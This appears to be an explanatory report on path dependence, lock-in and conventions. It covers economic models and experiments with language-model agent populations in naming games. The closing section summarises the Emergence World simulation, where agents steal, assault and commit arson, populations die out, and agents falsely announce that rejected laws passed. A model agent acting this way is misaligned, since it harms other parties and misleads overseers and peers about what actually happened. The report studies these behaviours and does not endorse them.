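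Reversal becomes harder as the lead grows. When A leads by six, an S agent gains 2 more units from A than from B, so a subsidy of 3 units would switch it back to B. When A leads by 20, the difference is 30 units, and the same subsidy would not change the agent's choice. A temporary subsidy therefore has to come early or be large.

In Arthur's model, each agent chooses once, and every past adopter counts towards the lead forever. In a world with turnover, newcomers resemble his arriving agents, but earlier adopters die. A note format's lead can shrink as its users die if its benefit depends on how many living agents use it. But if the benefit depends on how many readable notes already exist in that format, notes by dead agents still add to the lead. Durable artifacts can therefore lock newcomers into a choice made by agents who have all since died.

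### How many agents have to switch

Lock-in can also occur when agents can switch every turn without penalty, if they benefit from matching one another. In a simple coordination game, agents meet in random pairs. Each agent receives *a* if both use convention A, *b* if both use convention B, and nothing if they use different conventions.

Let *p* be the share of the population that uses B. An agent that uses B expects p × b, because it meets another B user with probability *p*. An agent that uses A expects (1 − p) × a. B is the better choice when

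p × b > (1 − p) × a, or p > a / (a + b)

If conventions A and B are equally good, B spreads only once more than 50 per cent of agents use it. If two agents who meet each receive 3 when both use B, 1 when both use A and nothing when they differ, this threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. Suppose 20 per cent of agents use B. A B user then expects 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from a meeting, while an A user expects 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The B users go back to A, although every agent would receive three times as much if all of them used B instead of A. At 30 per cent, B users expect 0.9 and A users expect 0.7, so the A users switch to B.

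The *critical mass* is the share of agents that must switch before the rest follow. Below it, the population is in lock-in as defined above, because each agent does best by staying with A although all of them would do better if everyone used B. Agents may already know that B is better and still lose by switching alone, so persuading them individually of this does not help. If just over a quarter of them were persuaded to switch together, the rest would follow.

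The calculation assumes that agents meet at random and respond accurately to payoffs. Language-model agents may do neither. Experimenters can instead measure a threshold with naming games, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word.

David (1994) applies similar reasoning to institutions in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*. Experience leads people to form compatible expectations, which let them coordinate without central direction. He also compares an organisation's channels and codes of communication to long-lasting capital equipment. If agents keep a shared register of food notes, each expects the others to look there and has to know how to read an entry. An agent that starts a better register gains little until others use it too.

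### When mistakes end a convention

The discussion so far has assumed that agents below the critical mass always choose the action that benefits them most. In practice, some of them make mistakes, and if enough of them do so at the same time, the population can cross the threshold.

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, analysed a coordination game played repeatedly by changing players. Each player knows only some of what earlier players did, chooses the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the players typically use the same convention almost all the time over the long run, regardless of where they started. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, found that continuing random changes of strategy drastically reduce the number of possible long-run outcomes.

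Page sets out the theorem that explains why the long-run pattern does not depend on where the population starts. A process has a single long-run pattern if it has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them stay the same, and it can get from any state to any other. The last condition fails without mistakes, because a population that uses A can then never reach B. Mistakes make that move possible, even if it is extremely unlikely.

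The favoured convention is the one that takes fewer simultaneous mistakes to reach. If convention B is worth 3 to each agent and convention A is worth 1, a population leaves A when more than a quarter of its agents make a mistake at the same time, but it leaves B only when more than three quarters do. Over a long enough period, the population will spend nearly all its time on B, even if it began on A.

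A simpler model than Young's gives a rough estimate of how long that takes. Every agent chooses the best reply to what the whole population did in the previous turn, and each has the same small, independent chance of choosing the other convention by mistake. The table shows how long a population that starts on A takes, on average, to cross the 25 per cent threshold.

| Number of agents | Chance of a mistake, per agent and turn | Mistakes needed in one turn | Average wait |
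|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6 | About 3,000 turns |
| 40 | 5% | 11 | About 340,000 turns |
| 20 | 1% | 6 | About 29 million turns |

With 20 agents and a 5 per cent chance of mistakes, the opposite move, from B to A, would need 16 mistakes in one turn. The average wait would be more than 100 million billion turns.

The longest runs in *TerraLingua* lasted 3,000 turns. A run of that length would have a 63 per cent chance of including the switch in the first row of the table, and almost no chance of including the one in the last. If agents used A throughout the run, an observer could not tell whether they would use it forever or switch after another few thousand turns. When mistakes are rare, lock-in therefore means a long wait before agents switch. Page notes that the wait can be so long that the eventual equilibrium becomes a meaningless prediction.

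The waits in the table are so long partly because the calculation assumes independent mistakes. Agents that run on the same language model may misread the same note in the same way, which makes six mistakes in one turn far more likely than calculated. Rule changes could also invalidate the result, since Page's theorem holds only if the rules stay fixed, and an operator can alter them at any time.

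### Whether the worse option wins

The coordination game shows that agents can get stuck with a worse convention, but economists disagree about how often this happens outside models. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) argues that writers on the subject treated evidence that early events matter as evidence of avoidable harm. It distinguishes three degrees of path dependence, which the table illustrates with agents that write food notes.

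| Degree | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects, but no better path was available | Agents settle on counting steps, and counting squares would have worked equally well |
| Second | The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known at the time | Agents settle on a format that suits a small map, and the map later grows |
| Third | Agents know of a better alternative that is worth its cost, or could have known, and still do not adopt it | Agents know a clearer format and would gain by switching together, but nobody moves first |

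Liebowitz and Margolis consider the first two degrees of path dependence common. Only the third involves a mistake that could be remedied, and they argue that it requires very restrictive conditions.

In an example of Arthur's, the first adopter receives 10 units from technology A and 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster with adoption. If every adopter receives the payoff set by the final number of adopters, B is better once there are more than 30. Adopters who know this and expect a large market will choose B from the start. If nobody knows that B is better, choosing A is at most a second-degree error. A third-degree error occurs only if somebody knows, or could find out, that B is better and still fails to profit from that knowledge. Such a person could buy the rights to B, subsidise its first users, and recover the cost from later ones.

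The best-known case in this dispute is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur's 1983 paper, Christopher Sholes chose the layout in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout, and teachers taught it. In 1985, David argued that these choices reinforced one another and kept typists on QWERTY even after August Dvorak introduced a better layout. Dvorak machines were scarce, so few people learned to use them, and the lack of trained typists kept the machines scarce.

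David also repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. This claim makes the case one of third-degree path dependence, but it also makes it harder to believe, because an employer could then have bought Dvorak machines, retrained its own typists and been better off within weeks, whatever other firms did. Liebowitz and Margolis say their 1990 study showed the case to be highly problematic. They add that readers accept David's strong claim more easily because he first establishes weaker ones.

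Their account of video recorders is more detailed. Sony's Betamax went on sale before VHS and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, though many writers have cited VHS as an inferior format that won through an early lead. The Betamax cassette was the size of a paperback and originally held one hour of recording. The larger VHS cassette held more tape, so VHS could always offer a longer recording time at the same picture quality. The American company RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. On this evidence, Betamax lost its early lead because many buyers wanted longer recording times than it offered.

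In his 2000 reply, David says his critics confuse several ideas. He argues that path dependence is a property of random processes, whereas the "sensitive dependence on initial conditions" that Liebowitz and Margolis describe belongs to chaos theory, which concerns deterministic systems. Some path-dependent processes have predictable outcomes, and some involve no inefficiency. He adds that he was motivated by an interest in bringing history into economics, not by inefficiency.

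David is right about the definition. In the urn, neither colour is better, yet the final share still depends on the early draws. But his reply does not support the 1985 paper's stronger claim that the keyboard industry had standardised on "the wrong system". Only evidence about typing speeds and retraining costs could establish that.

The remedies Liebowitz and Margolis propose depend on markets, because someone has to own the better technology or be able to charge later users for the help given to early ones. Arthur's 1983 paper deliberately excludes these remedies by assuming that technologies are open to all. That assumption fits many simulated worlds well, because agents usually can't own a note format or sell shares in its future success. The agents' main alternative is to agree to switch together, which is easier for agents that can send messages than for thousands of typewriter buyers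 who don't know each other.

### The same songs in parallel worlds

In *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts observed several histories of the same small music market, which nobody can do for typewriters. On their website, 14,341 participants could download songs they did not know. Some chose without any information about other people's choices, while others could see what earlier participants had downloaded. The researchers divided this second group among parallel worlds, which offered the same songs and started from the same point but developed separately.

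The design compares parallel worlds because, in a single market, people can always find some quality in a hit song that explains its success. A song has the same quality in every world, so quality can't explain why it does well in one and badly in another. Participants who chose independently provide an estimate of how popular each song would be without social influence.

Stronger social influence made success both more unequal and less predictable. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs still seldom flopped and the worst seldom became hits, but that any other result was possible. Early choices by other participants could therefore most affect the success of songs of middling quality.

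The experiment is good evidence that early events can change later popularity, but it does not show lock-in. A participant could download an unpopular song without losing anything, whereas an agent that adopts an unpopular convention fails to coordinate. A difference between worlds at the end of an experiment also might not be permanent.

In *Leading the herd astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) studied self-fulfilling prophecies by falsifying the popularity figures that participants saw for songs. In an ordinary market, a song with an early lead may simply be good, so its later success could come from the lead or from its quality. A false lead doesn't reflect quality, so if a song with false popularity attracts more real downloads than it otherwise would, the displayed popularity must have helped.

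### Replaying a simulated world

A simulated world allows a closer test because it can be replayed from a saved turn, which *TerraLingua* did not do. The saved state has to include each agent's memory, the map and the artifacts, and each copy run from it needs new random choices. All copies must use the same version of the language model, or a change in the model could be mistaken for an effect of history.

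Running copies of a saved simulation without changing them can rule out one of two explanations. If a fertile starting position or an unusual mix of personalities determined the outcome, as with the machine and its hidden number, the copies will end up much alike because the saved state includes that cause. If early chance events accumulate, as in the urn, the copies will diverge.

The experimenter can test whether a particular event mattered by comparing these copies with a second set in which only that event is different. The comparison has to be between whole sets, because any two single runs will differ by chance, and different endings in one pair wouldn't show that the event mattered.

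Arthur's model gives an idea of how many runs this takes. A has a 7 in 12 chance of winning the market if the first agent is of type R, but only 5 in 12 if the experimenter replaces that agent with one of type S. The experimenter would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level. With five runs of each, the number per condition in *TerraLingua*, they would usually miss it. Detecting the effect of an event that raised A's chance from 50 to 75 per cent would still take almost 60 runs of each version.

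Repeating the same change at later turns shows when a choice became hard to reverse. In Arthur's model, replacing an R agent with an S agent has no effect once A leads by six, because both would adopt A. In a world of language-model agents, the experimenter could delete the first example of a note format at turn 10 in some copies of the world, and all examples at turn 100 or turn 1,000 in others. If agents abandon the format after an early deletion but rebuild it after a late one, something besides the notes had begun to keep it in use. To test whether order itself matters, as Page's definition requires, the experimenter would keep the same events but swap the order of two of them.

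All these runs also have to continue long enough to show whether the difference between the two sets lasts. If it shrinks steadily, the changed event may only have delayed an outcome that both sets will eventually reach. Given Young's result, this is a real possibility in any world where agents occasionally make mistakes.

Lock-in needs a separate test, because agents may have no reason to leave a path-dependent outcome. The experimenter first switches a single agent to the alternative convention and checks whether it does worse than before. Then they switch a larger share of the population at once. If the others follow and all of them end up better off, the population was locked in to the old convention. If agents drift back even after all of them have switched, something other than the lack of a critical mass kept the old convention in place, possibly their language model's tendency to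 produce it.

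## Conventions among language-model agents: how they form, hold and are overturned

A convention can last because agents remember it or because their language model would produce it anyway. These causes are easiest to compare when the convention is no better than its alternatives, so researchers use the *naming game*, in which two agents score points for choosing the same word, no matter which, from a list.

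### How the game works

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) set up the game for language-model agents. A program picks two agents at random and shows both the same list of names, in a random order for each. Each agent chooses a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. The program adds both choices and the result to each agent's memory, which covers only its last few meetings, and then picks another pair.

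The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asks which name Player 1 should pick. It doesn't mention other agents or changes of partner, and it offers no reward for agreement across the whole group.

Suppose four agents play with the names Q and M. Each agent makes its first choice at random. After that, it chooses the name its partners have used most often in the meetings it remembers, or the one they used most recently if there is a tie.

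| Meeting | Agents | Choices | Points for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Q and M | −50 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | M and M | +100 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | M and M | +100 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | Q and M | −50 |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | M and M | +100 |

In the first meeting, agent 1 hears M and agent 2 hears Q, so in its next meeting each says the name it heard. Agent 2 therefore says Q to agent 3 in the fourth meeting. Agent 3 has already heard M twice, so a single Q doesn't change its choice. Agent 2 has now heard each name once and chooses the more recent one, M. From then on, all four agents choose M. If every first choice had been the other letter, the same meetings would have led all of them to Q.

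The agents need their memories to agree on one name. If they remembered only their latest meeting, agents 2 and 3 would have swapped names in the fourth meeting, and one agent would still be using Q.

### Agreement among 24 agents

In the main experiment, populations of 24 agents chose from ten letters and remembered five meetings. Every agent in a population ran on the same model: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first, several letters were about equally popular and few choices matched. Then one letter pulled ahead, and soon every agent used it. Populations on every model except Llama 2, the least advanced, had settled on one letter by population round 15. In the group's later papers, a population round has as many meetings as there are agents, so 15 rounds would be 360 meetings, or about 30 per agent.

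Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on a convention, in a similar number of population rounds. Populations that could choose from the whole alphabet also reached agreement, but always on the letter A, which single agents with no memory already preferred by a wide margin.

### Collective bias

The agents' initial preference for A is enough to explain its success. But Flint Ashery and colleagues also found *collective bias*, in which a population favours a name that its members do not favour when tested one at a time. To measure it, they asked agents with no memory to choose between Q and M, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each of the other models. They then ran 40 populations on each model and counted how often each letter won.

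| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that agreed on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50 per cent. This can't prove that a model has no preference, and a slight preference could grow as agents interact. But Llama 3 agents chose M a little less than half the time at first, and M still won every run. The evidence for Claude is weaker, since a fair coin tossed 40 times would split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8 per cent of the time.

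The bias arises from how a model responds to particular histories. After one meeting, Llama 3.1 agents treated the letters almost alike. They nearly always repeated a name that had matched, and nearly always switched to their partner's name after a mismatch. The difference appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had played M and heard Q, and then played Q and heard M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. When the letters in this history were swapped, agents chose Q only 45 per cent of the time, whereas unbiased agents would have chosen it 85 per cent of the time. Across the most likely histories, agents in their third meeting chose M 56 per cent of the time. As M became more common, more agents matched on it and then repeated it.

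Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined how collective bias depends on the number of agents. With two names and five remembered meetings, an agent's memory can be in only 1,365 states. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each name in each state, then simulated the game from these probabilities without calling the model again. They did this for four models and eleven word pairs sensitive to social bias, such as "her" and "his".

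In small populations, chance early on could lead agents to settle on either word. As populations grew, they settled on the same word more often, and above a certain size they always did, unless they failed to agree. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest of four population sizes and in all runs at the largest. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

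This limits how path dependent these conventions can be. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the first few adopters can decide which technology wins. But a large enough naming game in which agents start with empty memories would produce the same winner every time it was rerun, even though each agent's choices depend on whom it happened to meet.

### Memory and the shape of the network

In the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, restricted each of 16 agents to three fixed neighbours. In four of their eight networks, which they call decentralised, short chains of neighbours connected all the agents. The other four, which they call centralised, had tighter clusters or longer chains. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose from ten letters, and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings.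 Each combination of network and memory length had 18 runs of 1,600 meetings, for a total of 432 runs.

The table shows the shortest and longest memories. A run has settled once the number of names in use no longer rises noticeably above its final level, even if more than one name remains.

| Type of network | Meetings remembered | Matching choices at the end | Meetings until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
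| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Longer memory made decentralised networks settle more slowly and centralised ones much faster, but the centralised networks settled without agreeing on one name. Longer memory also left more names in use in both types of network, and centralised networks kept more names than decentralised ones.

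A likely reason is that agents in a cluster keep meeting the same neighbours and hearing the same name. An agent that remembers ten meetings can hear a different name from an outsider and still use its neighbours' name, so each cluster keeps its own. The agents that connect clusters do worst because they hear conflicting names and a long memory retains them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that these agents matched less often than others in all eight networks.

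A high rate of matching is poor evidence that all agents share one convention. In a world with a map, where agents mostly meet their neighbours, several conventions could last side by side while agents matched in nearly every meeting.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the choice probabilities from the group-size study. When each agent had only four neighbours, agreement took up to twelve times as long as when any two agents could meet. The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs under all conditions. One of the two exceptions was GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he". Among 10,000 agents, "she" won every run when any two could meet, but "he" won 95 per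 cent of runs when each agent had four neighbours.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

To test whether an established convention holds, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful coordination on one name and let the game continue. Populations running on three of the four models kept that name, whether it was M or Q. Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q switched to M immediately, although no agent was promoting it.

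The researchers then introduced *committed* agents, which always use the other name, and looked for the smallest number of them that could convert the rest of the population.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
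| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With the three Llama models, M was harder to overturn than Q, and M also usually won when agents started from nothing. In Claude populations, which had the weakest preference for M, both letters were equally hard to overturn.

The percentages are rough, since each agent makes up 4 per cent of a population of 24. For every model except Llama 3, the researchers allowed only 30 population rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time. The Llama 3 figures come from three runs per test, with agents that remembered only three meetings.

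In most of these tests, the committed agents were a minority. They don't have to reach the 50 per cent switching threshold for two equally good conventions by themselves, because agents they have influenced also spread the new name.

Suppose that in a large population using the name M, 20 per cent of the agents are committed to the name Q, and the rest use whichever name they heard most often in their last five meetings. By chance, about 6 per cent of these ordinary agents will have heard Q at least three times. They switch, which raises Q's share of the population to about 25 per cent. About 10 per cent of the ordinary agents then hear mostly Q, and Q keeps spreading until everyone uses it. If only 15 per cent of the agents are committed, Q stalls at a share of about 20 per cent. The critical mass in this model is about 16.5 per cent.

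Suppose the agents slightly favour Q and switch to it after hearing it in only two of their last five meetings. The critical mass for replacing M with Q then falls to about 3 per cent. Agents would switch back only after hearing M in at least four of five meetings, so the critical mass for replacing Q with M rises to about 40 per cent. A small asymmetry in how agents respond to their memories can therefore make one convention much harder to overturn than the other.

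Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured such differences for every pairing of eight words for emotions, using four open models, including the one that powered the agents in *TerraLingua*. They found that how firmly a convention holds depends on which alternative it faces. With the *TerraLingua* model, a committed group of 3 per cent could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. Another pair was more balanced, at 21 and 29 per cent. For some pairs, the population switched without any committed agents, and no committed group, however large, could bring the old word back.

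The same study found that the critical mass changes with population size and levels off only in large populations, so the figures for 24 agents may not apply to populations of thousands.

The critical mass also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. Passaro and colleagues tested networks in which a few agents, the hubs, had far more neighbours than the rest. The median critical mass was 16 per cent when committed agents occupied random positions, 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs, and 35 per cent when they occupied the least connected positions. For most models, networks were easier to tip than populations in which any two agents could meet.

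A minority too small to win can still break up an agreement. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that making up to 10 per cent of the agents stubborn hardly changed the average final opinion, but reduced the share of Llama runs that ended in consensus from 100 per cent to zero. The paper contrasts this with models of human opinion, where a committed minority typically wins the others over. But the result resembles those from the naming game, where populations also ended up with a mixture of names when the committed group was below the critical mass.

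### Comparison with people

Flint Ashery and colleagues compare their results with laboratory experiments that Damon Centola and others published in 2018. In those experiments, people played a similar coordination game, and the critical mass was about 25 per cent. Theoretical models give values between 10 and 40 per cent.

Claude's 21 per cent is close to the human figure, but the Llama results range from zero to 67 per cent. One model's result with one pair of letters is not a good reason to use agents as stand-ins for people, and Flint Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat agents that way. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), which uses simple rule-based agents, calls social simulation with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology".

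The human experiments are still useful for checking the basic mechanism. A committed minority can overturn a convention that everyone else follows, both in people and in language-model agents. The size of the minority needed has to be measured again for each model, and none of these naming-game studies used the leading models of 2026. Even the October 2026 paper by Passaro and colleagues relied on probabilities from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

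### The dispute over leaked training data

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents developed their conventions spontaneously. The models' training data probably includes much of the research on coordination games. If the models recognise the game, they may just reproduce what players in that research do, and an observer would see the same convergence either way.

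Barrie and Törnberg tested whether 14 models recognised the game by describing it to each model ten times. They asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge, but less reliably. Barrie and Törnberg think that disguising the names would not help much, because a model could still recognise the game's structure.

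They also object to a rule in the program's code that trims an agent's list of names after a match. They argue that the agent's reuse of the matched name is trivial if no other name is left on the list.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and does not guarantee agreement. Separate pairs can match on different names, and if each pair keeps its own, the population stays divided. Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. A model that believes this and keeps its first successful name would prevent general agreement, so the advice the models gave to Barrie and Törnberg can't by itself explain the result.

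Later experiments have weakened the objection about trimming. In the group-size study, the agents' memories lost only the oldest meeting and both names remained available at every turn, yet the populations still agreed in nearly all cases. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, from a different research group, offered all ten letters every time and still saw most of them fall out of use.

The objection about leaked data is harder to dismiss. Llama 3.1 agents repeated a name after a match and usually copied their partner after a mismatch, and they could have learned both habits from texts about games. But these habits aren't enough for agreement when there are only two names, because two agents that copy each other after a mismatch just trade names, as in the four-agent example. The agents must also have responded to older meetings in their memories, and they could not have learned from the research literature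 whether to settle on Q or M.

The dispute does not affect the finding that a population can agree without central direction, which holds regardless of where the agents' habits came from. The comparison with people who invent a convention is weaker, because agents applying learned rules would have produced the same curves.

The finding of collective bias also holds up, although training probably causes the bias in a broader sense. The rules treat Q and M identically and the program shuffles their order, so any difference most likely comes from the model's weights. But different models favour different names, so they are not reciting a published result.

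Leaked data is least convincing as an explanation for the committed-minority results. Agents that think they have a single partner can't act out a theory about minorities in a population, and most of the measured thresholds don't match the 25 per cent in the human experiments. Flint Ashery and colleagues go too far in their reply when they argue that agents following a learned strategy would never have abandoned an established name, because a sensible player who keeps failing with one name will try another. Their Llama 3.1 example is better, since those populations abandoned Q when it was working perfectly and no agent was promoting M.

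### Inherited or reinvented

The influence of training also makes it hard to tell whether agents inherited a convention or reinvented it. All 40 Llama 3 populations that started with empty memories ended up with M, so finding M in two successive generations is almost no evidence that the second learned it from the first.

Meaningless labels only partly remove the bias towards one option. Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings and kept only pairs for which agents with no memory had no clear preference. Llama 3 populations still favoured one string over the other. Researchers studying inheritance therefore need to test fresh populations with the same labels first, to see which one they choose by themselves.

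The experimenter can then plant the label that fresh populations usually reject. The stability test did this with Q and showed that a population can keep a convention, but the same agents stayed throughout, so it didn't test whether they could pass the convention on. To test that, the experimenter would replace the agents one at a time, as MacNeil and Sherif did with their groups of boys, using newcomers with empty memories. If agents still use Q after the whole population has been replaced several times, the newcomers must have learned it from their predecessors.

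Giving one agent's history to a different model helps show how much of a single choice comes from the agent's experience and how much from its model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert took 240 histories from their Gemini agents, recorded while several names were still in use, and gave them to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the Gemini agent's choice in 95.4 per cent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Most choices therefore followed from the history, not from something peculiar to Gemini. All three models may still share tendencies from similar training, and the few choices on which they differ could decide which name wins. A stricter test would keep the same model and swap the names within the history, the method that revealed Llama 3.1's bias towards M.

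Mixed populations would allow the strongest test, but Flint Ashery and colleagues mention them only as future work. A suitable pair of words comes from the group-size study, where populations of 24 agents tended to settle on "her" if they ran on Phi-4 and on "his" if they ran on GPT-4o, although single agents on the two models made nearly identical first choices. An experimenter could let a GPT-4o population settle on "his" and then replace its members one by one with Phi-4 agents. If the population switches to "her", the convention depended on the model. If it still uses "his" after the last GPT-4o agent leaves, the Phi-4 agents have inherited a convention they would probably not have chosen themselves.

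## Written rules, votes and enforcement in agent societies

A naming convention needs no enforcement because an agent gains by using the same name as everyone else. Written rules often require agents to give up a possible gain, such as money they could take from a neighbour. Whether agents comply depends partly on whether and how the rules are enforced.

A sentence in a prompt that calls theft illegal is a *text rule*. An agent that ignores it loses nothing unless someone reacts. It becomes a *social rule* if other agents retaliate against thieves or stop trading with them. A *coded rule* is part of the world's program, so agents can't break it. The program might offer no action for stealing, or it might block an agent from taking an item unless the owner consents.

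Emergence World, a two-week simulation by the company Emergence AI, has written rules, votes and enforcement. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 locations, where language-model agents choose from over 120 actions, called "tools".

| Kind of rule | Example in Emergence World | What happens to an agent that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Every agent must take part in town hall votes | Nothing, unless someone acts |
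| Social | Agents should not steal from each other | Victims and bystanders know the thief and can complain, retaliate or propose a sanction |
| Coded | Agents can vote only in the town hall | The program rejects the vote |

The designers made theft possible in this world to see who would steal. An agent that uses the theft tool takes all of its victim's credits, up to ten, and the program then moves the thief home. Punching and arson also have their own tools, with descriptions that label these acts illegal or criminal.

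It is less clear whether the rules forbid lying. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions, but none of the five constitutional articles or the warnings about crime in their appendix forbids it. Elsewhere they treat deception as breaking no explicit rule.

Earlier societies of language-model agents had less formal government. In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera ran large populations of agents in the game Minecraft for four hours, and the agents took on specialised roles and spread a religion. Akkil and colleagues classify governance in both Project Sid and Smallville as "soft norms". In Emergence World, a vote can change the world irreversibly, for example by deleting an agent.

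### From a draft to a change in the world

An agent that wants to tax idle agents, for example, might walk to the town hall and submit a proposal. An administrator, a language-model agent that the residents cannot see, checks that the proposal is clear and not a duplicate, and the residents then vote. If the proposal passes, the administrator carries it out, which can mean amending the constitution, adding a tool, creating or removing an agent, or changing a simulation setting.

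Article 1 of the constitution requires approval by at least 70 per cent of all agents, and the proposer counts towards that share. With ten agents, a proposal needs six more votes. Not voting has the same effect as voting against, so four agents that never vote can block every proposal. Deaths can make the threshold harder to meet. If it applies to living agents, three survivors have to be unanimous, because two out of three is 67 per cent.

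In the world that ran on GPT-5-mini, agents submitted proposals but nobody voted on them, although Article 2 makes non-participation a violation of civic duty. In the Grok world, agents made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote. Akkil and colleagues checked such offers against the records of votes and payments and could confirm only two trades across all five worlds. In one of these, the recipient said "the Signal is not for sale" and returned the credits.

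A successful vote can also fail to take effect. Agents in the world with mixed models proposed a new resident called Lux v1.07, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared among the residents. The paper counts an agent's later claim about Lux as misinformation because Lux didn't exist, but an agent that trusted the town hall's record could have made the same claim honestly.

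Agents also made the opposite error, claiming that rejected proposals had passed. Flora, an agent in the mixed world, announced "Article 15 is ACTIVE" after voters had rejected it. In another case, an agent that had voted on a proposal claimed, 37 hours after its rejection, that it had passed. Agents who believe such an announcement may obey or enforce a law that doesn't exist.

Both kinds of error matter more when a language model runs the town hall. Schneider argues in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that the dominant models have biases from their training data and design, which undermine any claim that they are neutral officials. The case of Lux suggests a more basic problem, since the official record included an event that had not happened.

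### Five worlds with the same constitution

Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds for 15 days each. Each world had ten agents and the same roles, starting constitution and resources. In four of the worlds, all the agents ran on one model, a different one in each world. The fifth world used a mixture of those four models.

| World | Proposals and votes | Votes in favour | Offences | Alive at the end | Articles added |
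|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 proposals, 332 votes | 98% | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate number | 55–85% | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Few proposals | High share | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Proposals, but no votes | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | Highest participation | Near 55% | 237 or 352 | 3 | 15 |

The offences are punches, thefts and arson. The totals for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, an article on Emergence AI's website, and most of the other entries come from the paper. The two accounts differ in places. The paper's figures for the mixed world add up to 237 offences, but the website gives 352. The website gives the Grok world's approval rate as between 55 and 85 per cent, while the paper describes it as high. The paper also gives two different figures for Flora's arsons, 28 and 56.

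Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and reported one representative run of each. They write that the details varied but the overall behaviour of each world was consistent. If they ran the Grok world five times and its population died out every time, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that extinction happens in more than about 55 per cent of such runs. Readers can tell from the single published run that these outcomes can occur, but not how much the number of offences or laws varies by chance. The researchers make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

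Their labels for the worlds are also questionable. Their guide defines "collapse" as a world with fewer than half its agents still operating before the end. By that definition the Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds all collapsed, but they applied the label only to Grok's. They called the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", a category that requires an intact population, although all ten of its agents had died.

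Press coverage was even less cautious. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, a Fortune news article (Angelo, 2026), reports 332 votes "in favor of" the Claude world's proposals, but 332 was the total, including votes against. The article also leaves out the repeated runs, so a reader would think each world had run only once. Its headline calls Claude the safest, which fits the crime count but not the paper's findings on honesty.

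### Laws and lies in the Claude world

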